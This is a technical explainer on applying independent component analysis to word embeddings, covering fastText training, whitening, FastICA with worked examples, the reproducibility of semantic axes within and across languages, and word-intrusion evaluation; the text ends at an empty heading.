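# Independent component analysis of word embeddings: whether semantic axes are reproducible within a language and consistent across languages

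## Word embeddings and the problem of reading their axes

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method that separates mixtures into their components. In the textbook example, two people talk at once in a room while two microphones each record a blend of their voices, and ICA recovers the separate voices from the recordings. Linguists and computer scientists have also applied ICA to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent words. A single number in such a list has no readable meaning, but ICA transforms the lists into new ones in which many of the numbers do. For example, one number may be high for words about ships and the sea, and another for first names.

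Most of the evidence on how dependable such themes are comes from two studies. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) compares the axes of seven languages. *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (Li, Matsuda and Yanaka, 2024) repeats the analysis within English, Japanese and Chinese, then tests the matches between them. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) follows Li and colleagues in labelling ICA axes by their top words, now with current models, but reports that on some data sets the words form no clear category.

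### How a program learns a vector for a word

A word embedding is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that represents one word. Programs learn embeddings from text, relying on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *Harbour* and *port* both appear near *ship* and *cargo*, so a method that records only neighbouring words will give them similar vectors without a definition of either.

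Skip-gram, which Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016) extend in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, turns the hypothesis into the task of predicting a word's neighbours. For each word w in a text, the program takes up to five neighbours on either side as correct answers, and for each neighbour it draws five random words from the vocabulary as wrong ones. Every word has two vectors, u for when it is the middle word and v for when it is a neighbour. The score of a pair is the inner product of w's u and the other word's v, found by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results.

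s(w, c) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

The program then adjusts the vectors a little so as to lower the loss

log(1 + e^(−s(w, c))) + Σ log(1 + e^(s(w, r))),

where c is the true neighbour and the sum runs over the random words r. A true neighbour with a score of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, and one with a score of −2 adds 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of true neighbours and lowers those of random words. Two words with many neighbours in common receive much the same adjustments and end up close together. At the end the program keeps the u vectors and discards the v vectors.

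fastText, the software of Bojanowski and colleagues, also uses the spelling of words. It learns a vector for every string of three to six characters, and represents each word as the sum of the vectors for its strings and a vector for the whole word. The strings in *where*, for example, include *whe*, *her* and *ere*. Rare inflected forms benefit most because they share strings with more common related words.

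Both main studies use ready-made fastText vectors from *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages* (Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018). Each language has its own model, trained without translations on Wikipedia and on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The variant Grave and colleagues preferred predicts the middle word from a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors. The web text came to 103 billion words for Russian, 30 billion for Chinese and under 2 billion for Hindi. The vectors also differ in quality. Accuracy on analogy questions (Paris is to France as Berlin is to what?) was 78 per cent for Chinese and 32 per cent for Hindi.

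For each language, the two studies take 50,000 words and make their vectors the columns of a matrix X, with d = 300 rows and n = 50,000 columns. Each row holds the values of one coordinate for the whole vocabulary. In an example from Li and colleagues, the vector for *Argentina* begins with 0.0088871 and −0.02218, and no fact about the country explains either number.

### Why a single coordinate has no meaning

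The axes are hard to interpret because the usual ways of using and testing embeddings don't depend on them. People usually measure the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is the inner product divided by the product of the two lengths. Bojanowski and colleagues, for instance, tested their vectors by comparing cosines with human ratings of word similarity. Rotating all the vectors together about the origin changes nearly every coordinate but preserves lengths and angles, so the cosines stay the same.

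In a two-dimensional example, the vector for *cat* is (3, 4) and the vector for *dog* is (4, 3). A rotation by about 53 degrees maps any vector (a, b) to (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b).

| | *cat* | *dog* | inner product | cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original axes | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 |
| after the rotation | (−1.4, 4.8) | (0, 5) | 24 | 0.96 |
| first coordinate doubled instead | (6, 4) | (8, 3) | 60 | 0.97 |

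The rotation changes *dog*'s value on the first axis from 4 to 0. Anyone who had read that axis as, say, tameness would have to explain why *dog* no longer has any, even though the two words are exactly as similar as before. In general, a rotation is a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix, so (Qx)ᵀ(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = xᵀy for any two vectors x and y. Reflections have the same property, and both kinds of matrix are called orthogonal. Every similarity test therefore gives the same result on all rotated versions of an embedding and gives no reason to prefer one set of axes. A rotation in 300 dimensions has 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 free angles.

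Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) point out in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* that training allows even more freedom. The skip-gram loss depends on the vectors only through inner products between a u and a v. Multiplying every u vector by an invertible matrix C, and every v vector by the inverse transpose of C, leaves these inner products unchanged. But C can stretch one axis more than another, which changes cosines, as the last row of the table shows. Two embeddings can therefore fit the training text equally well but score differently on a similarity test.

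The training objective used by Grave and colleagues is not strictly invariant to rotation, because their model multiplies each neighbour's vector, coordinate by coordinate, by weights that depend on the neighbour's position in the sentence. This ties training to one particular set of axes. Rotating the finished vectors still leaves their cosines unchanged.

Repeated training shows the same thing in practice. Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, ran word2vec, the program that introduced skip-gram, 128 times on shuffled copies of the English Wikipedia. Each run gave the space a new random orientation, but the cosine between *cat* and *dog* barely changed. It was 0.6805 in the first run, 0.6840 in the second and 0.6782 in the third. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves the rotation result for embeddings inside prediction models, which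 leads to the same advice, to interpret the relations between vectors and not the coordinate values.

### Correlation and independence

Choosing among the possible axes requires a property that changes when the axes are rotated. ICA uses statistical independence, which is easy to confuse with the weaker property of being uncorrelated.

Each row of X can be treated as a variable with one value per word. Its mean is the sum of the values divided by n. Its variance is the average squared difference from the mean, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two rows y and z is the average, over all words, of a word's difference from the mean on y times its difference from the mean on z. The correlation coefficient is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. It lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when words that are high on one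 row tend to be high on the other. Two variables are uncorrelated when the coefficient is 0.

Two variables are independent if knowing the value of one doesn't help in guessing the other. Formally, their joint probability must equal the product of their separate probabilities, p(y, z) = p(y)p(z), for all values. Independent variables are always uncorrelated, but uncorrelated variables aren't always independent. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) gives a counterexample in which the pair (y, z) takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with probability 1/4. Both means are 0 and the product yz is always 0, so the correlation is 0. The variables are still dependent, because z is 0 only half the time overall but always 0 when y = 1.

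Rotating this example by 45 degrees moves the four points to (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). On the new axes, each coordinate is 0.71 or −0.71 with equal probability, whatever the other coordinate is, so the two are now independent. They are uncorrelated and have equal variances both before and after the rotation, so correlation gives no reason to choose between the two sets of axes. Independence does, because the coordinates are independent only on the second set.

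### Principal components and whitening

The older way of choosing axes, principal component analysis (PCA), works with correlation alone. First subtract from each row of X its own mean. The covariances between the rows then form a 300 × 300 matrix Σ = XXᵀ/n, with the variances on its diagonal. A matrix of this kind always factors as

Σ = EDEᵀ,

where E is orthogonal and D has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. The columns of E are the new axes, and the diagonal of D holds the variance of the data along each of them. PCA rotates the data to EᵀX, whose rows are uncorrelated. The first row has the largest variance that any direction offers, the next row the largest among directions at right angles to it, and so on down.

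If no two variances are equal, the PCA axes are unique apart from their signs. In *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Zobnin (2017) trained two fastText models on the Russian Wikipedia with the same settings and listed the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on every axis. For the leading principal components, the lists from the two models overlapped heavily, far more than for the raw coordinates. The overlap faded for later components, because their variances are so close together that small differences between two trainings can mix neighbouring axes. Zobnin also proved that if the interpretability of an axis is measured by whether similar words have similar values on it, the total over all axes is the same for every rotation. A rotation can therefore make some axes more interpretable only by making others less so.

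Whitening adds one step to PCA. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*, describes it as a rotation onto the principal components followed by a rescaling, which divides each row by its standard deviation:

Z = D^(−1/2)EᵀX, so that ZZᵀ/n = I.

All rows of Z are uncorrelated and have variance 1. (When Yamagiwa and colleagues speak of PCA-transformed embeddings, they mean this whitened matrix.) But multiply Z by any orthogonal matrix Q and the result is just as white:

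(QZ)(QZ)ᵀ/n = Q(ZZᵀ/n)Qᵀ = QQᵀ = I.

Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, state that a matrix W whitens the data whenever WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, a condition that infinitely many matrices satisfy. PCA can rank directions by their variance before whitening, but afterwards every direction has variance 1 and every set of perpendicular axes is uncorrelated, so variance and correlation no longer help to choose the axes.

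ICA models the data as X = AS, where the rows of S are the independent components and the mixing matrix A combines them into the original vectors. Once the data have been whitened to give Z, S must equal QZ for some orthogonal matrix Q, and ICA looks for the Q that makes the rows of S as independent as possible. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) says that whitening is "only half ICA", which is almost exactly right as a count of unknowns. For 300-dimensional embeddings, the mixing matrix has 90,000 entries. The covariance matrix supplies 45,150 distinct numbers, which leaves the 44,850 angles of the rotation to be found.

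In principle, the independent components in this formulation also do not depend on the arbitrary coordinates that training produces. If an invertible matrix C transforms the embedding X, then CX = (CA)S, so the same S still fits, with CA as the mixing matrix.

### Two questions about the axes

In practice a program has to search for Q, and the search can produce different results. Li and colleagues attribute this to the random starting point of the usual algorithm, too few words, and noise in the data. They therefore ask whether the same axes return when someone repeats the analysis of one language, which they call intra-language consistency.

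The other question is about inter-language consistency, or whether languages analysed separately yield corresponding axes. English and Japanese word vectors come from unrelated spaces, so comparing them requires a list of translations. An English axis and a Japanese axis correspond if, for example, *ship*, *sail* and *harbour* score high on the English axis, their Japanese translations score high on the Japanese axis, and other words score low on both.

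An axis can reappear every time ICA is run on one language's embeddings and still have no counterpart in other languages. Repeated runs on a fixed matrix X use the same text and trained vectors, so a peculiarity of that text can reappear each time. In Russian embeddings, Zobnin found principal components that reflected capital letters, non-breaking spaces and the vocabulary of Wikipedia's discussion pages. Chinese and Japanese scripts have no capital letters, so ICA could find a capitalisation axis in every run on Russian embeddings with nothing in Chinese or Japanese to match it.

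An axis can also match across languages without being reliably reproducible within either one. Suppose an axis for ships appeared in half of all runs on English and half of all runs on Japanese. A researcher who ran each language once would find both axes about one time in four, and the translated words might agree closely on them. The correspondence would be real, but a colleague who repeated only the English analysis would have an even chance of finding no ship axis.

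## How independent component analysis finds axes

In the ICA model X = AS, every word has d hidden scores, s₁ to s_d, and its vector is a weighted sum of them,

x = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_d s_d,

where a₁ to a_d are the columns of the mixing matrix A. If s₁ measures how closely a word is connected with ships, then a₁ is the direction in which that connection shifts the word's vector. Researchers observe only X, and have to estimate both A and S from it. Two assumptions make this possible: the rows of S are independent, and they do not follow the normal distribution, the bell curve that statisticians also call Gaussian.

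After centring and whitening the data to get Z, a program searches for the orthogonal matrix Q that makes the rows of S = QZ as non-Gaussian as possible.

### Why mixtures look more normal than their sources

The search for non-Gaussian rows relies on the central limit theorem, which says that a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution. One die shows each number from 1 to 6 equally often. The sum of two dice peaks at 7, and the sum of ten dice looks much like a bell curve. Under the ICA model, each raw coordinate of a word vector is a weighted sum of 300 independent sources, and so is the projection of the vectors onto any other direction. Hyvärinen and Oja argue that the projection should therefore be least Gaussian when all the weights but one are zero, and so it equals a single source.

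Kurtosis makes the argument exact. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1,

kurt(y) = (average of y⁴) − 3.

A normal variable has kurtosis 0. The value is positive when most scores lie close to the mean and a few lie far out. The kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a variable by t multiplies its kurtosis by t⁴. A mixture y = t₁s₁ + t₂s₂ therefore has

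kurt(y) = t₁⁴ kurt(s₁) + t₂⁴ kurt(s₂), with t₁² + t₂² = 1,

where the condition on the weights keeps the variance at 1. If both sources have kurtosis k, an equal mixture has t₁⁴ = t₂⁴ = 1/4 and kurtosis k/2. An equal mixture of 300 sources with a kurtosis of 30 each has a kurtosis of only 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from a normal distribution. In the two-source case, the maxima lie exactly where one weight is 1 or −1 and the other is 0.

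The aim, however, was independence, and a non-Gaussian row is not obviously an independent one. Hyvärinen and Oja connect the two through mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only when variables are independent. For rows that are uncorrelated and have variance 1, it equals

I(y₁, …, y_d) = C − [J(y₁) + … + J(y_d)],

where C is the same for every rotation. J is negentropy, the amount by which a variable's entropy (its unpredictability) falls short of that of a normal variable with the same variance. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so J is never negative. The rotation that makes the rows most non-Gaussian in total is therefore also the one that makes them least dependent.

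### The FastICA algorithm

Calculating negentropy exactly requires the whole distribution of y, and kurtosis has the drawback that a few extreme words can dominate it. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a single word with a score of 35 adds 35⁴/50,000, or about 30, to the kurtosis. FastICA, the algorithm that both main studies use, can work with a less sensitive approximation,

J(y) ∝ [(average of log cosh y) − 0.3746]²,

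where 0.3746 is the average for a normal variable. The function log cosh y behaves like y²/2 near zero and like |y| − 0.69 far out, so it grows only in proportion to the distance. The word with a score of 35 adds just 0.0007 to the average.

FastICA finds one row of Q at a time or all of them together. For a single row w, a vector of length 1, it begins with a random direction and repeats the update

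w⁺ = average of [z tanh(wᵀz)] − average of [1 − tanh²(wᵀz)] × w,

where z runs over the whitened word vectors. It then divides w⁺ by its length to get the new w. The function tanh is the derivative of log cosh, and 1 − tanh² is the derivative of tanh.

The formula comes from applying Newton's method to the condition for a maximum of the contrast. At a maximum, no small rotation of w increases the contrast, so the average of z tanh(wᵀz) must be parallel to w. Newton's method normally inverts a d × d matrix at every step, but because the data are white, Hyvärinen and Oja can replace that matrix with a multiple of the identity, which simplifies the step to the update above. The update has no step size to choose, and if the ICA model holds, its error shrinks at least quadratically near a solution.

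Run separately, the 300 rows could all converge to the same source. Symmetric decorrelation prevents this by replacing the matrix of rows after every update with

Q ← (QQᵀ)^(−1/2) Q.

The new matrix satisfies QQᵀ = I, so its rows are again perpendicular. This symmetric version treats all the rows alike. The alternative is to find the rows one at a time and keep each new row perpendicular to the earlier ones, which gives the earlier rows priority.

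The program stops when the inner product of each row with its previous version is almost 1 or −1. Both values count, because w and −w define the same axis. For an English model trained on a small corpus, Yamagiwa and colleagues set the tolerance to 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to a turn of less than a thousandth of a degree. They allowed up to 10,000 updates, both for this model and for the seven languages. Stopping the English model after 100 updates lowered its test scores only slightly.

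### A worked example with 100 words

Suppose that a vocabulary has 100 words, of which ten concern ships and ten concern food. One word, *galley* (a ship's kitchen), belongs to both groups. The themes are independent, since one in ten ship words concerns food and so does one in ten words overall. Give each word a score of 3 on a theme it belongs to and −1/3 on a theme it does not. Both rows of scores then have mean 0 and variance 1. Let the embedding mix them as

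x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ + 2s₂,

where s₁ is the ship score and s₂ the food score.

The two coordinates each have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4. PCA finds a variance of 9 along the direction (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1).

| words | raw coordinates | whitened principal components | independent components |
|---|---|---|---|
| *galley* | (9, 9) | (4.24, 0) | (3, 3) |
| 9 other ship words | (5.67, 2.33) | (1.89, 2.36) | (3, −0.33) |
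| 9 other food words | (2.33, 5.67) | (1.89, −2.36) | (−0.33, 3) |
| 81 remaining words | (−1, −1) | (−0.47, 0) | (−0.33, −0.33) |

Ship words and food words have the same score on the first principal component and lie at opposite ends of the second, so neither component isolates one theme. Both components have a kurtosis of 2.56, about half that of each source (5.11). The log-cosh contrast is also higher for each source (0.0089) than for the first principal component (0.0011) or the second (0.0054).

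In the whitened plane, the ship axis lies at 45 degrees to the first principal component. Let FastICA start at w = (0.8, 0.6), which is at 36.9 degrees. Over the 100 words, the average of z tanh(wᵀz) is (0.3646, 0.1910) and the average of 1 − tanh²(wᵀz) is 0.7952. The update gives

w⁺ = (0.3646 − 0.7952 × 0.8, 0.1910 − 0.7952 × 0.6) = (−0.2716, −0.2861),

and dividing by the length gives (−0.688, −0.725). The sign has changed, which does not matter, and the axis now lies at 46.5 degrees. A second update moves it to 45.07 degrees, and a third leaves an error of about a ten-thousandth of a degree. On this axis the ten ship words score 3 and all others −0.33 (after a change of sign). The perpendicular axis does the same for food.

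Even in this two-dimensional example, a search that started exactly on either principal component would never leave it, because the ship words and food words would turn it equally in opposite directions. A random start is very unlikely to fall exactly on one. In 300 dimensions with real data, the starting point can affect which axes the search returns.

### What the theory guarantees

The central theoretical result, according to *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning*, is that linear ICA can identify the sources if all of them are non-Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Oja add that this still holds if one source is Gaussian. If two or more are, the data contain no information about how to separate the Gaussian sources from one another. For example, two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance form a round cloud of points that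 looks the same after any rotation. ICA can still find the non-Gaussian sources, but a program told to produce 300 axes will fill the remaining dimensions with arbitrary ones.

Three things remain undetermined even when all the assumptions hold.

- Scale: doubling a row of S and halving the matching column of A leaves X unchanged. The convention is to give every row variance 1.
- Sign: multiplying both the row and the column by −1 also leaves X unchanged.
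- Order: any source can come first, because the terms of the sum can change places. Variance cannot rank the sources as it ranks principal components, because they all have variance 1.

Yamagiwa and colleagues set the sign and order of the axes using skewness, the average of s³ over all words. Skewness is positive when the longer tail of a distribution lies on the positive side. They flip every axis with negative skewness, then sort the axes from most to least skewed. In the example above, the axis with ship words at −3 has a skewness of −2.67, so they would flip it, moving the ship words to +3. The order is less reliable than the sign because cubing gives extreme scores a large effect on skewness. In a vocabulary of 50,000, one word with a score of 30 adds 0.54, enough to move an axis past many others.

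Himberg and Hyvärinen write in *ICASSO* that real data never follow the ICA model exactly, so the contrast function may have many equally good optima. In that case the independent components "are simply not well-defined". Even when data do follow the model, a finite sample gives slightly wrong axes. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001) observe in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis* that the estimated components are often not independent in practice.

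If we replace *galley* in the 100 words with a word about ships only, and a neutral word with a word about food only, the themes are no longer independent. A ship word is then never a food word, and the correlation between the themes is −0.11. ICA must return uncorrelated axes, so it cannot return the themes exactly. By symmetry, the ship axis it finds gives ship words 3.00, food words −0.17 and the other words −0.35. The theme is still easy to recognise, but food words now differ from the other words on the ship axis.

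No one has shown that independent themes generated word embeddings, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A first name is rarely also a verb, for example, so those two themes are not independent. According to Hyvärinen and Oja, the rows of S in such cases are the directions that projection pursuit would find. Projection pursuit is a search for directions in which the data look interesting, usually because they look non-Gaussian. These axes can be useful and repeatable, but the theorem no longer implies that they are the true sources.

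### Why a linear transformation makes no difference

Training can leave an embedding rotated or stretched in arbitrary ways, and ICA removes the effect of both. Suppose that C is any invertible matrix and that someone analyses CX in place of X. Whitening X gives Z, and whitening CX gives some other matrix Z′. Every step so far is linear and invertible, so Z′ = MZ for some matrix M. Both matrices are white, hence

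I = Z′Z′ᵀ/n = M(ZZᵀ/n)Mᵀ = MMᵀ,

which means that M is orthogonal. The stretching has disappeared, and what remains is a rotation (or reflection) of the same cloud of words. The least Gaussian directions rotate along with the cloud, so every word keeps its score on every axis, apart from the usual freedom of sign and order.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this by multiplying each language's vectors by a separate random matrix that rotated and stretched them. They then searched for translations of English words in five other languages. With ICA axes, the nearest word was the right translation 19.5 per cent of the time before the distortion and 18.6 per cent afterwards. The Procrustes method, which uses known translations to fit the best rotation from one language to another, fell from 85.0 to 18.7 per cent because a rotation cannot undo stretching. ICA's advantage here was its stability, since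 Procrustes was far more accurate on the original vectors.

The invariance also applies only to changes to the coordinates. Adding, removing or reweighting words changes the averages in the FastICA update, and therefore the axes. For the small English model, Yamagiwa and colleagues drew 100,000 words at random in proportion to their frequency and added about 15,000 rarer ones, so common words counted many times, whereas in the seven-language analysis every word counts once.

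### From word counts to fastText

In *WordICA*, Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010) applied ICA to words before learned embeddings became standard. They counted how often each word occurred next to each of the most common words in a corpus, added 1 to every count and took the logarithm, which reduces the influence of very frequent words. The resulting matrix X has a row for each context and a column for each word. They reduced its dimensions with PCA and ran FastICA with tanh and symmetric decorrelation, the same procedure later studies apply to embeddings.

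In their first experiment, Honkela and colleagues took 100 words from 4.9 million words of e-mail on a mailing list about neural networks, used 2,000 possible following words as contexts, and extracted ten components. *Will*, *can*, *may* and *should* scored highest on one component, and *science*, *university* and *engineering* on another. *Model*, *network* and *problem* scored high on a third, and their plurals scored high on that component and one other. Some components were less clear. The first mixed *or* and *and* with forms of *be* and *have*, which Honkela and colleagues attributed to the small number of components.

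For a larger test, they used 10,000 words from a 22-million-word collection of Project Gutenberg books and compared the components with 58 grammatical categories from a hand-tagged corpus. Their measure gives a pair of axes a high score when the words of one category lie along one axis and those of another category lie along the other. With 20 to 80 components, ICA scored clearly higher than singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA. Both methods started from the same reduced data, so the difference came from ICA's rotation, which placed the categories closer to single axes.

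The categories were mostly grammatical because the contexts were the immediately neighbouring words. The fastText vectors in the two main studies were trained on wider contexts and much more text, and their axes are often about topics. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how non-Gaussian 300 of these axes are in each of seven languages. A normal distribution would have a value of 0 in every column.

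| language | median skewness | median kurtosis | mean kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.84 | 30.1 | 129.6 |
| Spanish | 1.84 | 24.2 | 54.4 |
| Russian | 1.75 | 22.6 | 48.7 |
| Arabic | 1.50 | 23.6 | 57.0 |
| Hindi | 1.01 | 20.1 | 35.7 |
| Chinese | 1.34 | 11.8 | 15.6 |
| Japanese | 1.88 | 21.3 | 58.4 |

All 300 axes in all seven languages have positive kurtosis. The mean kurtosis is well above the median in each language, especially English, so a minority of axes must have extremely long tails. Yamagiwa and colleagues leave open whether the differences between languages come from the languages themselves or from the training. The amount of web text cannot be the whole explanation, because Chinese had far more of it than Hindi, yet the Chinese axes have lower kurtosis.

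The figures also imply that words must have graded scores on a typical axis, rather than just two values as in the 100-word example. If an axis had one value for words in the theme and another for all other words, a kurtosis of 30.1 would imply a skewness of about 5.7, but the English median skewness is 1.84. Many axes probably also have some words far out at the negative end.

### Whether the search could find spikes in noise

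A search through 300 dimensions for the least normal direction will find one that looks slightly non-normal in any finite data set, even one made of random numbers. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018) showed in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions* that, for purely Gaussian data, how non-normal a direction can look depends on the limit of the ratio d/n as the number of dimensions d and the number of points n both grow.

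- If the ratio grows without bound, some projection of the noise can approximate any distribution whatever.
- If it settles at a positive number, some non-Gaussian distributions are within reach and others are not.
- If it goes to zero, all projections look Gaussian.

Bickel and colleagues say their warning applies to several methods, including ICA. However, *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) cites a later proof that projection pursuit with a different measure can recover real structure even when d grows in proportion to n.

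Yamagiwa and colleagues reply that their ratio is 300/50,000 = 0.006, so spurious structure is unlikely. They add that noise would be unlikely to produce so many axes common to all the languages. The first argument is reasonable but incomplete. The theorem concerns a limit, and 0.006 is small but not zero. The theorem also concerns the overall shape of a distribution, whereas a single point can make kurtosis large.

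A rough calculation shows how much kurtosis noise could produce. Whitened vectors in d dimensions have an average squared length of d. If an axis points straight at one random vector of typical length, that vector's score is √300, or about 17.3, while the other scores remain close to normal. The kurtosis is then about

d²/n = 300²/50,000 = 1.8.

The longest of 50,000 random vectors would have a squared length of about 410 and give a kurtosis of about 3.4. Even the Chinese median of 11.8 is more than three times as high, so noise of this kind cannot explain the typical axis in any of the seven languages. It could still explain some of the weakest axes, which the medians don't describe. The margin narrows quickly as the number of dimensions grows. In another of Yamagiwa and colleagues' data sets, which has 100,000 vectors with 768 dimensions, d²/n is already 5.9.

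In the small English model, Yamagiwa and colleagues found the ICA axes far more non-Gaussian than the principal components of the same whitened data. Large differences in length between word vectors could give every direction long tails and high kurtosis, but those differences alone would affect both sets of axes about equally. The direction of the axes must therefore matter.

An axis can have high kurtosis because of many words or just one. The English median of 30.1, for example, could come from a theme of about 1,400 words with equal scores or from a single stray word with a score of 35. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the words.

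## How an axis is given a meaning, and how that is tested

The axes that ICA returns have no names, so researchers label each one using the words that score highest on it. Li and colleagues take the top three words, giving English labels such as [boat sail buoy], [sum cosine ray] and [film gore cinema]. Yamagiwa and colleagues use only the top word, but first scale each word's vector of scores to unit length.

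Dividing each score by the length of the word's vector can change which word ranks first. Suppose one word scores 12 on an axis and its vector has length 30, while another scores 9 and has length 15. The first word has the higher raw score, but after scaling it has 0.4 and the second has 0.6. Scaling therefore favours words with small scores on the other axes.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, give the example of *ultraviolet* in GloVe, another set of English word vectors. Its scaled score is 0.535 on an axis they call [spectrum], 0.265 on [chemistry] and 0.220 on [space]. The squares of all 300 scaled scores add up to 1, so [spectrum] accounts for 29 per cent of the total. To decide which scores are significant, they compare each with a normal distribution of variance 1/300, which the coordinates of a random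 direction would roughly follow. After correction for testing 300 axes at once, the threshold is about 0.21. *Light* passes it on [spectrum], [function words] and [boxing], the last presumably because of *light heavyweight*. The cosine between *ultraviolet* and *light* is 0.485, of which [spectrum] contributes 0.296. PCA axes give the same cosine, but as the sum of many small contributions.

A word can combine several axes. In the small English model that Yamagiwa and colleagues trained on text8 (17 million words), *ferrari* scores high on [cars] and [italian], and *kurosawa* on [film] and [japanese]. They chose these words because both scores were high, so the examples don't show how many words combine two axes this clearly. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, search for combinations by multiplying a word's scores on two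 axes. In vectors trained on English fiction, multiplying scores on a sound axis and an animal axis gives *growl*, *barking* and *purr*.

### What the top words leave out

Three words are 0.006 per cent of a vocabulary of 50,000. They don't show whether the theme covers 50 words or 1,400, or whether words halfway down the ranking still fit it.

Liu and Han (2026) carried out a fuller check in *ICA Lens*, applying ICA to the internal activations of three language models, the numbers a model computes as it reads text. Where the top examples left a pattern unclear, their annotators also read examples from the middle of the range, near zero and on the opposite side. They then wrote sentences to test each label. A component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on advice about fighting a dragon in a video game, and 0.2 on a similarly built sentence about leaving before dinner. The annotators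 could label 142 of 150 randomly drawn components, and were highly confident about 127. A second expert tested those 127 with new sentences, fully supporting 121 labels and partly supporting the other six. These figures may be somewhat favourable, because the second expert had seen the original labels and the sample included only components on which the algorithm had converged.

The negative side of an axis often has no meaning. Musil and Mareček trained 512-dimensional vectors on a large news corpus and assigned each word to the axis on which it had the largest absolute score. They counted an axis as one-sided if more than 70 per cent of its words were on one side. On average over several runs, about 361 axes were one-sided and 161 were not (the published averages add up to slightly more than 512). They suppose that the one-sided axes carry the themes and the others carry mostly noise.

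Some axes have a meaning at both ends, so a label taken from the top words alone would miss half of it. In vectors trained on the English Wikipedia, Musil and Mareček found an axis with *feminist*, *headmistress* and *abbess* at one end and *Harold*, *Robert* and *Arthur* at the other. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* lists the ten lowest words as well as the ten highest. On one axis for a data set of exam questions, the top words are animals, shapes and units, which resemble the answers, and the bottom words are about education and questioning.

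An axis can also reflect word frequency rather than meaning. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, examined the first 100 axes of a text8 model and found one on which more frequent words score higher. Its top words are *s*, *and*, *was*, *in* and *by*. Such an axis seems to be rare, and Yamagiwa and colleagues report that frequency affects the leading principal components more than the ICA axes. The choice of vocabulary also affects the labels. Oyama and colleagues take theirs only from words that occur at least 100 times in the corpus, and without that cut-off rare words could head many of the lists of top words.

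### The word intrusion test

People can find a theme in almost any short list of words, so the word intrusion test checks for one more strictly by adding an unrelated word to the top words of an axis. If the axis has a clear theme, the intruder is easy to spot, like *hamster* among *windows*, *microsoft*, *linux*, *unix* and *os*.

Yamagiwa and colleagues use a version that needs no judges. For each axis a, a program takes the five top words and draws an intruder at random from the words that score in the lower half on a and in the top 10 per cent on some other axis. It then calculates

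DistRatio = (1/d) Σ_a InterDist(a) / IntraDist(a),

where IntraDist(a) is the average distance between two of the top words and InterDist(a) is the average distance from the intruder to the top words. They compared four ways of choosing axes for the text8 vectors.

| axes | what the method looks for | DistRatio |
|---|---|---|
| ICA | non-Gaussian scores, measured by log cosh | 1.57 |
| varimax | a few large scores on each axis | 1.26 |
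| PCA | directions of greatest variance, then whitened | 1.13 |
| ZCA | whitened axes that change the original vectors least | 1.04 |

All four methods rotate the same whitened embeddings, so their ratios differ only because each puts different words at the top of its axes. A ratio of 1 means that the top words are no closer to one another than to the intruder, and ZCA, which stays nearest to the raw coordinates, scores barely above 1. The other ratios can be roughly converted to cosines if we assume that all the vectors have the same length, the top words all have cosine c with one another, and the intruder is at right angles to them. The ratio is then 1/√(1 − c), so ICA's 1.57 corresponds to a cosine of 0.59 between top words, and varimax's 1.26 to 0.37.

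Varimax is a closer relative of ICA than the table suggests. Statisticians devised it for factor analysis, where it looks for the rotation that maximises

Σ_a [(average of s_a⁴) − (average of s_a²)²].

On whitened data the average of s_a² is 1 for every axis, so varimax maximises the total kurtosis, which makes it ICA with kurtosis in place of log cosh. Both methods search for non-Gaussian axes, so that search alone can't explain the gap between 1.26 and 1.57. The gap probably arises because a few extreme words affect kurtosis much more than they affect log cosh. The score also depends on how far the search has converged. In a separate comparison, ICA scored 1.42 after 100 updates and 1.55 after 10,000.

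A more basic weakness of DistRatio is that its distances come from the same embedding that supplied the axes. A set of misspellings, or of words from a single website's menus, could lie close together and score well without sharing a theme that a reader would recognise. The average also doesn't show how many of the 300 axes are good. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) criticises the version with human judges for giving only a yes-or-no verdict on each axis. Oyama and colleagues avoid both the single average and the yes-or-no verdict by computing a ratio for each axis, using the most distant of 100 intruders. They then draw their map of related themes from the best 150 axes.

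### Intruders found by people and by language models

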